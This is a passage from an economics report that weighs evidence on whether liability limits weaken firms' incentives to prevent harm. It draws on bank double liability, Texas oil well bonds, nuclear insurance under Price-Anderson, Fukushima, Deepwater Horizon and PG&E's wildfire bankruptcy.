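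A likely explanation is that a producer had to persuade someone else to guarantee some of its liabilities. As the American Economic Association explains, insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record. A producer with little money and many past violations would have faced a high premium, and the drillers with the worst records did leave the industry. An insurer can screen out bad risks this way even if it guarantees only a small part of the possible bill, provided the firm's record shows how dangerous it is.

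### Moving danger into small firms

The Texas rule reduced the number of firms with few assets, but liability can also increase it, because a large company that fears a lawsuit may leave dangerous work to a small one. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this effect in American industries between 1967 and 1980, when companies faced growing liability for diseases that appear many years after exposure to a dangerous substance. They found that the number of small firms grew in the more hazardous industries, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20 per cent.

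Their study is often cited, but it is weaker evidence than the studies of *Bestfoods* and Texas. It compares industries that differ in much besides their hazards, over a period when new rules on pollution and workplace safety were also changing how firms operated, so small firms could have become more common in hazardous industries for other reasons. The increase also does not show that small firms were less careful than the large firms they replaced.

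The Texas records give some indication of how many small firms are really parts of larger groups. Of 10,489 oil and gas operators, Boomhower found that 1,175 had declared a link with at least one other. Treating linked operators as a single firm barely changed his results, so most of the small producers seem to have been really small, unlike the divided taxi fleets of New York. However, the records would not include undeclared links.

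Selling a hazard to a poorer company has the same effect as moving it into a subsidiary, and recent work suggests that this happens with oil wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 working paper, tracked the ownership of American wells. Low-earning wells are sold especially often, and are especially likely to go to companies with low revenues. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar unsold wells, but its owner is less likely to plug it.

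Output does not rise after a sale, as it should if the buyers were better at running old wells. Their main advantage may instead be that they have less to lose from leaving the wells unplugged. According to the NBER, the United States has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells and nearly a million wells that are still producing.

These sales went the opposite way from those in Texas in 2002, when leases moved from small producers to larger ones. The theory predicts this difference, because a buyer that can escape the clean-up bill can outbid one that cannot. The Texas rule reduced that advantage by making poor producers pay something towards the risk in advance.

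### Liability in the laboratory

Researchers can vary firms' assets in a laboratory experiment, which they cannot do with real firms. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2014), Vera Angelova, Olivier Armantier, Giuseppe Attanasi and Yolande Hiriart had participants play firms that could spend money to make an accident less likely. An accident harmed a third party, and some firms had too few assets to compensate that party fully.

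In a laboratory experiment, participants invested more in safety under strict liability or negligence than when they faced no liability, and the two rules worked about equally well. Participants who could not pay for all the harm were about as careful as those who could. Shavell's theory predicted this result for the amounts used in the experiment.

An earlier example shows how that can happen. Moderate care cost 3 and cut the probability of an accident by 5 percentage points, so it was worth buying for any injurer that stood to lose more than 60. If an accident does harm of 100, an injurer with assets of 70 would therefore take the same care as one that could pay in full. Being unable to pay in full changes an injurer's behaviour only when it makes a precaution no longer worth buying.

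More surprisingly, participants who faced no liability invested far more in safety than self-interest could explain, so liability raised this investment by less than the theory predicted. Many people evidently dislike harming others even when they would not have to pay for the damage, and some managers presumably feel the same.

It is hard to know how far these experimental results carry over to companies. A participant in an experiment decides alone and knows that somebody else will suffer for it. In a company, shareholders may never learn that a plant has postponed a repair, and the manager who postponed it may have a bonus at stake. Managers at the plants in Akey and Appel's study had consciences too, but the plants still cut back on prevention when their parent companies gained protection from liability.

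### From routine harm to rare disasters

The field studies measure harm that happens often enough to count. Disasters are so rare that a change in the law could make them much more likely without any study detecting it. Akey and Appel's employment figures cover about 93,000 plant-years, where a plant-year is one plant observed for one year. Roughly a quarter of these, or 23,000, come from affected plants after the ruling. Suppose each plant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic release each year. Researchers would then expect about 0.23 catastrophes in the data, or about 0.47 if the ruling had doubled the danger, so the most likely number is zero in either case.

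Routine pollution is also a poor substitute for the missing data. A company that can pay for small leaks has good reason to prevent them, even if it does little to prevent an explosion that would bankrupt it, so a clean record may reveal little about the larger danger.

The size of the effect does not generalize to catastrophic technologies either. A small Texas producer faced a bill for one well that might be several times its annual revenue. A catastrophe could exceed a company's means by far more, and the excess risk would then depend on how quickly additional care reduces the danger. Studies of landfills and oil wells cannot measure that for a different technology.

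## Evidence from banks whose shareholders could lose more than they invested

*Bestfoods* and the Texas bonds changed what parent companies and oil producers could lose, but ordinary shareholders kept their protection. Banking history offers a more direct test of what happens when shareholders have less protection. Until the 1930s, most American banks operated under double liability. If a bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could also owe up to the par value, or face value, of their shares. Some states gave shareholders of the banks they chartered ordinary limited liability, which historians call single liability, so researchers can compare similar banks under the two rules.

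### What an owner would owe

Suppose a bank has issued 1,000 shares with a par value of $100, and an investor later buys 50 of them for $150 each, or $7,500. The bank fails, and its assets fall $40,000 short of what it owes. The authorities charge shareholders $40 a share, so the investor pays $2,000 on top of the $7,500 already lost. If the shortfall were $250,000, the charge would stop at the par value of $100 a share. The investor would pay $5,000, and depositors and other creditors would bear the remaining $150,000 of the shortfall. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* points out that double liability is still a form of limited liability, with a higher limit.

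Double liability raised the amount shareholders could lose by about half, because the extra liability was limited to the par value of their shares. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, report that par value made up only about half of a typical state bank's equity, because banks also kept past profits. The banks they studied owed about $82 for every $100 of assets, so their owners had about $18 at stake under single liability and about $27 under double liability.

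All national banks, which held federal charters, had double liability, and by 1930 so did state banks in 34 states. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system, said double liability would keep shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations". Courts enforced the rule strictly. Shareholders who sold after a bank got into trouble still had to pay, and in some states sellers remained liable for up to a year if the buyer became insolvent. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal deals with last-minute sales in a similar way.

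Double liability also isolates the effect of incentives. If fewer banks fail after a government makes them hold more capital, the owners may have become more careful, or the banks may have had more money to absorb losses. Under double liability, shareholders paid only after a bank had failed, so their payments could not keep it solvent. If banks with double liability failed less often, it must have been because someone behaved differently.

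But double liability could also have made banks riskier. The United States had no federal deposit insurance until 1934, so depositors had good reason to watch their banks and withdraw money from reckless ones. Double liability gave depositors some protection, so they had less reason to do this. Rich people might also have avoided bank shares, leaving the shares to people with little wealth to lose.

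### Early comparisons between states

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, studied 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell. This last result is relevant to Jensen and Meckling's argument, which predicts that firms will gamble after losses.

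Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states from 1892 to 1930 and also concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking. States with single liability had more bank failures in normal times, but fewer during banking crises, particularly in 1930. Comparing whole states cannot easily separate the effect of the liability rule from that of other differences between states, such as falling farm prices or stricter bank supervision in some of them.

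### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found differences in liability between individual bankers. Under the common law, a wife's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could seize it. New England states then passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards, so only bankers who had married earlier could still lose their wives' money.

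Two bankers might each own $20,000 and have wives who each brought $30,000 to the marriage. The one who married before the law could lose $50,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $20,000, even if their banks had the same legal form.

Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age, but the effects were largest for those whose liability the laws reduced most, which age would not obviously explain.

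This is good evidence that personal liability restrains the people who run a bank. It does not show that passive shareholders would restrain them.

### Neighbouring banks in the Great Depression

Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks between the end of 1928 and February 1933. They paired areas with single liability with neighbouring areas that had double liability, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. The two areas in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks followed different policies. National banks in the two areas had also failed at similar rates. The comparison covers only banks of similar size. The table gives approximate rates calculated from the published differences.

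| What happened to the bank | Double liability | Single liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed permanently | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Another bank took it over | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Closed and later reopened | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Raised new capital after losses | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Any of these | 29% | 37% |

Banks with single liability were 29 per cent more likely to get into trouble, and they did worse in all eight pairs. Most of the difference comes from takeovers, which in this period were usually rescues, although healthy banks can be taken over too. In 84 per cent of the deals with adequate records, the banks wrote down their capital when they combined.

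The effect might instead reflect worse economies or weaker supervision in the single-liability states. To check the first possibility, Aldunate and colleagues used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to measure how hard the Depression had hit each state. With this adjustment, the estimated effect rose from 8.4 to 10 percentage points but was less precise and no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. Other banking rules were not systematically weaker in the single-liability states, and controlling for all the measured differences in regulation at once reduced the effect to 6.3 points. The study covered only twelve states, so some unmeasured difference between them could still affect the result.

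In 1928, before the Depression, the two groups had similar amounts of debt and cash, so a supervisor who looked only at those would have missed the danger. The extra permanent closures came mainly from loans that borrowers did not repay on time, and much less from bank runs. The owners of single-liability banks may have allowed riskier lending before 1929, or gambled after the first losses. The balance sheets contain too little detail about loans to show which.

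### Why other studies disagree

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, reached a less favourable conclusion about double liability. They studied banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where state banks had single liability. All the banks belonged to the Federal Reserve System and so followed similar rules. They compared the gap between state and national banks in New Jersey, where their liability differed, with the gap in New York, where it did not.

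Between 1925 and mid-1929, double liability made no detectable difference to how much cash or capital banks held. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 per cent of their deposits every six months compared with double-liability banks. Anderson and colleagues argue that depositors protected by double liability watched their banks less closely, which may have cancelled out the owners' greater caution.

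The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Both found no clear difference in the risks that appeared on balance sheets before the crash. Aldunate and colleagues also counted failures, which can reveal bad loans that don't show up on a balance sheet. They attributed the larger withdrawals from single-liability banks to the banks' worse condition, while Anderson and colleagues attributed them to more alert depositors. Both explanations could be true, since alert depositors would be the first to leave a weak bank.

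The evidence on crises is mixed. Calomiris and Wilson studied about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 and found that the assets of those with limited liability fluctuated less. Mitchener found no significant link between liability and bank closures across American counties in the same years. Goodspeed's study of banks before 1863 found that those with single liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but no more likely in ordinary years, which is the reverse of Grossman's pattern.

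The matched comparison deserves more weight than the state and county averages because it compares neighbouring banks of similar size, and local shocks caused many of the failures in the Depression. Together with the marriage study, it is fairly strong evidence that greater liability reduced risk. It is much less certain how large the effect was and whether it was always present.

### Unlimited liability at the City of Glasgow Bank

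In 1849, shareholders had unlimited liability in 141 of 146 British banks. One of these, the City of Glasgow Bank, had the third-largest branch network in the country when it collapsed in October 1878. Button, Knott and colleagues report in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* that its published accounts had shown £1.5 million of equity, although its debts exceeded its assets by £5.2 million. Four borrowers had received three-quarters of its loans.

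The liquidators first demanded £500 a share, more than four times a teacher's annual earnings. Only a third of the shareholders could pay in full, so the liquidators demanded another £2,250 a share from those who still had money. That third paid almost three-quarters of the shortfall, and depositors got all their money back. *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain* (Acheson and Turner, 2008) reports that the failure bankrupted the vast majority of the shareholders.

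Unlimited liability therefore compensated the creditors, but it did not prevent reckless lending or fraud. The shareholders could not limit risks that the directors had hidden from them, and the share price barely moved before the collapse. Many of the directors were heavily in debt to the bank, so the threat of owing more probably did little to deter them. Seven of the bank's managers and directors went to prison for eight to eighteen months.

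Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, in *The case for tiered liability*, ask why Britain missed the chance to put more liability on the people in charge and less on everyone else. The Companies Act of 1879 instead opened the way to limited liability for all shareholders, including senior executives. LoPucki's plan would also treat insiders and investors differently, by removing limited liability only from those who control a company.

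The case also shows how joint liability can spread a failure. The small Caledonian Bank had become the registered owner of £400 of City of Glasgow shares, which it had accepted as security for a loan to a whisky distillery. The Caledonian's shareholders began to sell their shares, and the liquidators forced the bank to stop trading so that those shares would not pass to people who could not pay. The bank eventually owed only £11,000, but the stoppage cost it almost £63,000.

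Much like Grundfest, Victorian critics of unlimited liability predicted that rich investors would sell their shares to poor ones, leaving creditors with shareholders who couldn't pay. Button and colleagues find no strong evidence that this happened. Acheson and Turner examined the occupations of shareholders in the major Scottish banks and found few people with little wealth before the failure, and no increase immediately after it. Directors had to approve every sale of shares, and in England and Ireland sellers remained liable for three years after the sale. These safeguards would be harder to apply to shares that are traded every second.

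### Did investment dry up?

American national banks raised capital under double liability for about 70 years. This does not fit the strong form of the prediction, made by defenders of limited liability, that investors will refuse to put money into companies if they can lose more than they invested. By the 1920s many rural areas seem to have had too many banks, and some of the country's largest banks were in double-liability states such as New York. Double liability could still have discouraged some investment, and the presence of large banks in those states does not rule this out, because states with large financial sectors were also more likely to adopt the rule.

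Unlimited liability had a clearer drawback: it kept banks small and local. Investors were reluctant to own part of a large bank because it could lose far more than they could afford, and directors could not check the wealth of thousands of distant shareholders. After 1879 most British banks moved to reserve liability, which capped what each shareholder could owe at a fixed multiple of the investment. In 1889 only two banks still had unlimited liability. A wave of mergers followed, and by 1921 the five largest banks held over 70 per cent of deposits. Button and colleagues count the end of unlimited liability as one of several causes.

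British banks did not become more reckless as their shareholders' liability fell. English and Welsh banks raised the share of their assets that was safe and easy to sell from just under 30 per cent in 1878 to a little over 40 per cent by the end of the century, while their lending to industry fell. The Glasgow failure may have frightened bankers into caution even as the law protected their shareholders better.

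California's proportional liability, which lasted until 1931, applied to ordinary companies as well as banks. The state's industry did not visibly suffer, but this does not show how much more people would have invested under limited liability. Proportional liability would have spared Glasgow's richer shareholders most of the second demand, but depositors would not have received that money.

Double liability ended in the United States mainly because the bills fell on many shareholders who had played no part in running the failed banks, and whose finances the Depression had already hurt. Federal deposit insurance also seemed to make the rule unnecessary. The law professors Macey and Miller argue that abandoning it was a mistake driven by politics. *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, by Wilson and Kane, offers an economic explanation instead,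 arguing that the rule worked less well once many scattered investors owned the shares. The shareholders in Glasgow had also gained public sympathy, and a relief fund collected almost £380,000 for them. Any law that makes small investors pay for a disaster may face the same pressure just when victims need the money.

### From bank failures to accidents

Depositors, unlike most accident victims, are voluntary creditors. Depositors in New Jersey's single-liability banks received higher interest and could withdraw their money if they became worried, and their vigilance restrained those banks somewhat. People living near a dangerous plant cannot restrain it this way, so making shareholders liable to them could improve safety by more than it did in banking. It also would not make them less watchful, since they already had little power over the company.

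The size of the possible loss, however, suggests that extra liability would do less for catastrophic technologies than for banks. A bank's creditors can lose no more than the bank owes them, so even a modest extra charge on shareholders can cover a useful part of the shortfall, but the harm from an accident has no such limit. The owners of the hazardous plant in the earlier examples have $1 billion at stake. If a rule like double liability raised this by half, as it did for the typical state bank, they would spend $9 million on care instead of $6.9 million, and the yearly risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 per cent. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the risk would still be more than six times the best level for a $10 billion accident and more than 600 times the best level for a $1 trillion one.

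Bank failures were also common enough for owners to fear them. About a third of the state banks in the Depression study got into trouble within four years, whereas the owners of a plant with a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident each year may never see one.

It was also easier to collect money from these banks' shareholders. Most of the City of Glasgow Bank's 1,819 shareholders lived in Scotland, and only about 0.5 per cent lived overseas. Many travelled to Glasgow to pay in person. American banks could not open branches in other states. Their managers and directors usually owned many of the shares, so the people who could lose most were often the people making the loans. A large modern company may have investors all over the world who hold its shares through funds and know little about its risks. Making a founder or a controlling parent company liable would be closer to what worked in these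 banks than making all of those investors liable.

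## Evidence from industries that have had or could have catastrophic accidents

Banks failed often enough for economists to compare hundreds of them under different rules. Reactor meltdowns, well blowouts and mass poisonings are much rarer, so the evidence comes from single disasters and from laws that governments wrote in case one happened. It is fairly easy to establish who paid for each disaster, but harder to tell whether the firm would have been more careful if it had expected to pay more.

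### How American nuclear operators share the bill

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations, because one accident could bring claims far larger than the insurance they could buy. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which capped liability for an accident. Originally, private insurers would pay the first $60 million, the government would pay up to $500 million more, and nobody would owe anything beyond that, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share to the owners of reactors. By 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence, the owners had taken over all of it.

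The scheme now has two layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. Together, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion, the most that the industry can owe for an accident at one reactor. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for anything above that. In 2024 it extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The deadline affects only new reactors, because existing ones stay covered for as long as they operate.

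Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. Victims could therefore wait more than six years for all the money. Faster payments might ruin some owners. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the owners they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year.

In return for the cap, victims can claim compensation more easily. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims need to prove only their losses and that the radiation caused them. The operator's cover also pays if a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue.

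No accident has yet required payments from the second layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that they soon advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. A worse accident could exhaust both layers. When owners apply to renew a reactor's licence, they estimate the economic damage that a severe accident would cause outside the plant. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the worst-case estimates in these applications ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The current pool would cover less than a third of the highest estimate.

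### What the pool does to an operator's incentives

If an accident used up the pool, each reactor's owner would pay $165.9 million towards it, whether or not their reactor was the one that failed. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that pooling therefore leaves operators no reason to weigh the cost of their own plant's hazards. This slightly overstates the problem, because the operator would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times as much as the claims from the public.

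A hypothetical company shows how much the cap matters. It owns one reactor worth $5 billion and has $5 billion of other assets. Each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident that would destroy the reactor and do $50 billion of harm to other people. A new safety system would cost $1 million a year and halve that chance. It would prevent about $1.4 million of expected losses a year, so it is worth installing. The table ignores the $500 million of private insurance.

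| Rule | What the company would lose in an accident | What the safety system is worth to it each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap and pool | $5.2 billion | $129,000 |
| No cap | $10 billion | $250,000 |
| No cap, and enough assets to pay for everything | $55 billion | $1,375,000 |

Repealing the cap would nearly double the system's value to the company, but the company still would not install it. The cap accounts for only about a tenth of the shortfall, and the company's lack of assets accounts for the rest. A cap weakens the incentives of a very large company more, because such a company could pay the damages if there were no cap.

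The pool also gives owners a reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. If every reactor had the same 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident and every accident used up the pool, an owner would expect to pay about $8,000 a year for accidents at its own reactor and $780,000 for accidents at the other 94. American owners do inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979. The pool was probably not their main reason, because each reactor's maximum share was then only about $5 million. They had more to fear from a second accident that might have led the government to close every plant.

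Insurance premiums reward care at a particular plant to some extent. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool of companies that sells this cover, inspects each site and adjusts the premium for its record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's own assessments. But the premiums are small, averaging about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor in 2025, and they depend mostly on the reactor's size and how many people live nearby. Insurers also refund part of the premiums after ten years if claims have been low, but the refund depends on the whole industry's claims. For the second layer of cover, the premium was a flat $30,000 per reactor in 2019, however safe the reactor was.

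The government did no better at rewarding safety when it provided the cover itself. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that nuclear operators paid a fee that depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running its plant more safely. The paper proposes a government scheme with risk-based fees for AI developers.

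Nuclear insurers seem to have estimated the frequency of serious reactor accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later review of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer. This gives some reason to hope that insurers can price rare accidents. However, their policies pay only up to a fixed sum, so they have had little reason to estimate how much harm the very worst accident would do.

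### What the cap is worth to the industry

If operators had to insure against all the harm they might do, their premiums would be higher. Economists treat the difference as a subsidy and have tried to measure it.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued the subsidy from the liability cap at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. They based these figures on the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident, and fitted a curve to estimate the probability of every level of damage in between. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

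In *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies instead of premiums to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. This figure is hard to reconstruct, because the office expected an accident with $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, which comes to only $15,000 a year.

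Anthony Heyes, who had helped to correct the 1990 estimate, later called both the original and the corrected version "at best, unreliable" in *Regulation* (2002), because they assume that the insurer knows the true risk and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought that nobody knows the true risk. He guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table converts this range for a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

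| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $22 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million |
| Heyes's later range | $40 million to $2.4 billion |

The highest estimate is 4,000 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the problem of fat tails described earlier, and little of it from differences in the years and caps the estimates refer to.

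The 2011 meltdown at Japan's Fukushima plant has not settled how much the insurance subsidy to nuclear power is worth. *Nuclear insurance subsidies cost from post-Fukushima accounting based on media sources* collected news estimates of the disaster's cost, which ranged from $20 billion to $525 billion, and divided the cost by the electricity the plant had produced over its lifetime. This gives the cost of insuring a plant that is certain to have an accident, whereas a fair premium would spread the cost over all the plants that might have had one.

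These figures also overstate what operators would pay if Congress repealed the cap without requiring full insurance. They measure the price of full insurance, but a company with $10 billion has little reason to buy $100 billion of coverage voluntarily. Part of what people call the Price-Anderson subsidy is therefore due to limited liability.

Some defenders of the Act deny that it is a subsidy, since the government has never paid a claim above the cap. Heyes answers that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would gain whether or not he crashed. The industry's stronger argument is that the Act guarantees victims a large fund, which ordinary lawsuits might not. It can also argue that rival fuels are subsidized too, so removing only this subsidy might not improve matters. Heyes accepts that such an argument is possible in principle, but he would prefer the government to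 give the industry cash, which would support nuclear power without weakening the incentive to run plants safely.

The cap has almost certainly increased the activity level. Companies told Congress repeatedly, from 1957 to 2005, that they would not take part without it. They had an interest in saying so, but their behaviour in the 1950s was consistent with the claim. The cap's effect on care is much less clear, and Heyes found little or no hard evidence of one. In a Canadian court case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter used an internal memo to argue that regulation left the utility Ontario Hydro some discretion over safety, and that it considered cost when using that discretion. Winter was confident that the Canadian cap made accidents more likely but said nobody could calculate by how much.

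When liability is capped, operators do not pay most of the cost of a large accident, so safety depends heavily on the regulator. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed rules that would extend licence renewals and concentrate safety requirements on accidents it considers credible and significant. If it misjudges which accidents are credible, the threat of damages will do little to make operators guard against those it wrongly excludes.

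### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

A 1961 Japanese law made nuclear operators liable for all the harm from an accident, with no cap, whether or not they were at fault. They also had to hold insurance or similar security of 120 billion yen for a large site. The law made an exception for extraordinary natural disasters, but the government did not apply that exception when an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Three reactors melted down, and well over 100,000 people left their homes.

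The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen. The government's estimate of the total cost, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors, had reached 23.4 trillion yen by the end of 2023. The Japan Center for Economic Research put it at 35 to 81 trillion yen in 2019, according to Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than nine times TEPCO's net assets, so the company was judgment-proof.

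Parliament therefore set up a fund in 2011 that gave TEPCO the money to compensate victims. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities repay the fund over decades, so their customers pay much of the bill. In 2012 the state put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took majority control. The shares lost around nine-tenths of their value but still exist, and TEPCO's lenders got their money back. Victims have received more than 10 trillion yen, four times what the company was worth.

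Japan thus ended up with something like the American system, in which other operators and the public pay most of the bill, although its law was quite different. It had to design the arrangement after the accident, too late to affect how carefully anyone ran the plant. American victims would not necessarily be better compensated. A three-reactor accident would raise the American cap to $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, while damages to the Japanese public have exceeded $90 billion.

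In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, whose defences were designed for about 6 metres. Managers asked for further study and did not build a higher wall. Their decision fits Shavell's model, because a company that could never pay for a meltdown had less reason to build a higher wall. It could also have been an honest mistake, since the calculation relied on a forecast that some experts doubted. Parliament's investigators also blamed the regulator, which they thought had become too close to the companies it supervised.

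The first explanation looks incomplete when Fukushima Daiichi is compared with the Onagawa plant. Onagawa was closer to the centre of the earthquake, and its owner, Tohoku Electric, was a smaller utility than TEPCO under the same liability law. But Tohoku had built the plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. The law and the owner's limited assets cannot explain why Tohoku prepared for a large tsunami and TEPCO did not.

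In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, a sum no individual could raise. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025 because it found that the executives could not have foreseen the danger clearly enough. Criminal courts had already acquitted three former executives.

### A cap that did not protect BP

In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil leaked from BP's well for 87 days. American law made BP pay the whole cost of the cleanup, but capped its liability for other losses, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. BP eventually estimated its total cost, including fines and penalties, at about $65 billion before tax.

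The cap did not limit what BP paid. It did not apply to a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and in 2014 a federal court found BP grossly negligent. It also did not cover fines. In any case, BP had given up the cap within weeks, while the White House was pressing it to pay, and agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. It could afford this because it had been worth about $180 billion on the stock market before the explosion. BP sold assets and suspended its dividend, but it did not go bankrupt. Taxpayers bore some of the cost, because BP could deduct much of the bill from its taxable income.

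The other companies involved paid less than BP. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, settled with BP for $4 billion. Transocean, which owned the rig, asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under a shipping law from 1851. The court found Transocean at fault, but less so than BP. Transocean paid the government $1.4 billion.

If a driller worth $2 billion had owned the well instead of BP, it would have gone bankrupt with or without the cap on damages, because BP spent about $14 billion on the clean-up alone. Federal law required an offshore driller to show that it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the possible spill. An industry-financed fund could have added up to $1 billion. Fishermen, hotels and the Gulf states, or taxpayers, would have borne most of the remaining losses.

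The smaller company would also have had less reason to be careful. Before the explosion, BP sent home a team of contractors who could have tested the cement in the well. The test would have cost about $128,000 plus up to half a day of drilling time at around $1 million a day, for a total of up to roughly $600,000. A company that stood to lose $65 billion should have paid that price for any precaution that reduced the chance of a blowout by at least 1 in 100,000. For a company with $2 billion to lose, the precaution would have been worth the price only if it reduced the chance by at least about 1 in 3,000. Investigators disagreed about whether the test would have revealed the problem, but the same comparison applies to any precaution.

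BP's own conduct is also hard to explain by limited liability, because BP could pay and almost any useful precaution would have been worth its price. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster described a series of bad decisions by BP and its contractors, many of which saved time on a well that was weeks behind schedule. Workers misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The federal agency in charge had too little expertise and collected revenue from the drilling it was supposed to regulate. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, so BP had reason to know that its safety management was weak.

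After the spill, some members of Congress tried to raise the cap to $10 billion or abolish it. Smaller oil companies objected that they could not buy that much insurance, so only the largest companies would be able to drill. Congress left the cap in place, apart from later adjustments for inflation. The smaller companies were probably right, but losing them is not clearly a reason to keep the cap. When Texas made oil producers post bonds, many small producers left and safer companies took over most of their output.

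### PG&E and the victims who became shareholders

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to much of northern California. Its equipment started many of the fires that burned the region in October 2017. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

PG&E's liability had no cap, and California courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns even if the utility took reasonable care. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of insurance for the year of the Camp Fire, and its shares were worth about $25 billion just before the fire began. The company expected claims of more than $30 billion and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

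PG&E eventually agreed to pay $25.5 billion. Insurers that had already compensated their customers, and investors who had bought claims from them, received $11 billion. Local governments received $1 billion. The remaining $13.5 billion went to a trust for about 70,000 people who had lost relatives, homes or businesses. Half of that was in PG&E shares, so the trust came to own more than a fifth of the company, and victims' payouts depended on the share price. By 2024 the trust was paying about 70 per cent of the approved value of their claims. The old shareholders had lost most of their money but kept part of the company.

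Bankruptcy left victims with a loss that they could not recover from the shareholders because of limited liability. They still received something, because a monopoly that sells electricity to millions of people is valuable even after a disaster. A bankrupt company with no future profits could not have compensated its victims with shares.

The Camp Fire began when a worn, nearly century-old metal hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined less than $4 million. It was already on probation for crimes connected with a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno. The federal judge supervising its probation criticised it for paying $4.5 billion in dividends while it fell behind on cutting trees near its lines. The theory would predict these dividends, but solvent companies also pay dividends and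 postpone maintenance, and PG&E had a large franchise value to protect.

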